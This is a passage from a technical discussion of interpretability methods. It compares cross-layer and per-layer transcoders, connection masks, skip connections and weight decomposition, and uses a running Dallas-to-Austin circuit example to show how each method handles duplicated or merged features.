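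With random pushes, however, the loss would also penalize correct features. In the example of forty date-detecting neurons, the twenty in the second layer respond to the original stream, while the CLT's shared feature reads only at the first layer. Pushing in the direction that the earlier layer actually wrote would avoid this:

$$\lVert J_{\ell}\,y^{\ell-1}-\hat{J}_{\ell}\,y^{\ell-1}\rVert_2^2 .$$

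The date-detecting neurons in the second layer hardly respond to what the first layer wrote, so the loss doesn't penalize the shared feature. It correctly penalizes the merged Dallas feature, but it also penalizes a feature that only absorbs an amplification, because the later layer does respond to the earlier one. Training on this loss would therefore bring back the repeated features.

One could exempt responses that point in the same direction as the earlier write, but a relay that changes a feature's direction would still count as a step. The loss also measures only the effects of small changes. If layer 2 writes a fixed amount of "say Austin" whenever Texas is present, reducing Texas slightly has no effect, so the loss doesn't detect a dependence that removing Texas altogether would reveal.

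### Limiting the connections between features

One researcher has trained CLTs in which each feature may depend on only a small set of earlier features. A mask learned during training determines which connections are available, and the final mask is the same for every prompt. This is meant to make the circuit easier to read, since a feature with ten inputs is easier to understand than one with ten thousand.

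The researcher tested the method on Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Reconstruction improved as features kept more connections, but errors built up from layer to layer even with every connection available. With about 100 connections per feature, many of the features and connections made sense. But many other features never fired, and some that did were too narrow, such as separate features for elephants, lizards and cats instead of one for animals. The researcher drew no firm conclusion about the method and expected obvious gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

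Sparse connections make a graph simpler but not necessarily more faithful. In the Dallas sketch, the PLT has two connections between features, the CLT that keeps Texas has one, and the merged CLT has none. A penalty on connections would therefore add to the incentive to merge.

### Giving up cross-layer writes

PLTs completely remove the problem of long-range writes, but they produce duplicate features. Draye and colleagues attribute graphs of hundreds of nodes partly to this duplication.

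Linear skip connections might remove some of this repetition. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose added them to transcoders for several models in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025). On the small model Pythia-160M, with 32 active features, prediction loss rose by 0.73 percent with skip connections and 1.23 percent without them, and the features remained as easy to interpret. In the Dallas sketch, a skip connection could strengthen "say Austin" at layer 3 without a feature, which would leave the two real steps at the right layers. But Paulo and colleagues did not trace any circuits, and skip connections generally didn't improve the replacement score on GPT-2.

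Duplicates may also be less common than the Copenhagen graph suggests. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders trained on neighbouring MLP layers learned disjoint sets of features, while those trained on the residual stream learned similar ones. PLT graphs could still contain duplicates, since two features with different directions can fire for the same concept on a given prompt.

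Another option is to use the original model's own parts. Neurons have a known location, and in late layers a sparse selection of them matched the MLP's local responses better than published transcoders did. However, each neuron may serve many concepts. Bushnaq and colleagues instead split the model's weight matrices into simple parts. They train these parts so that only a few matter on any input and switching off any combination of the others changes the output as little as possible.

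Each part belongs to one matrix in one layer and works with the model's own nonlinearities, so it can't take over a later layer's computation. The method raised the prediction loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 in both conditions described above and when the researchers replaced one layer at a time. The end-to-end transcoders sometimes did better in the condition they were trained for.

The evidence for the method comes mainly from very small models. When the researchers searched longer for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant parts to switch off, they found some that broke the model's predictions. The parts also varied more between random starts than the features of ordinary PLTs did. If several layers strengthen the same concept, the analyst will find parts for it in each layer.

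With PLTs, neurons or weight parts, analysts have to group the repeated nodes themselves. This takes a lot of work, but they can test each grouping before they accept it, for instance by removing the Texas nodes and checking whether "say Austin" stays active. A CLT makes these groupings during training, and if it has merged the Texas step with another, the graph has no separate Texas node to test.
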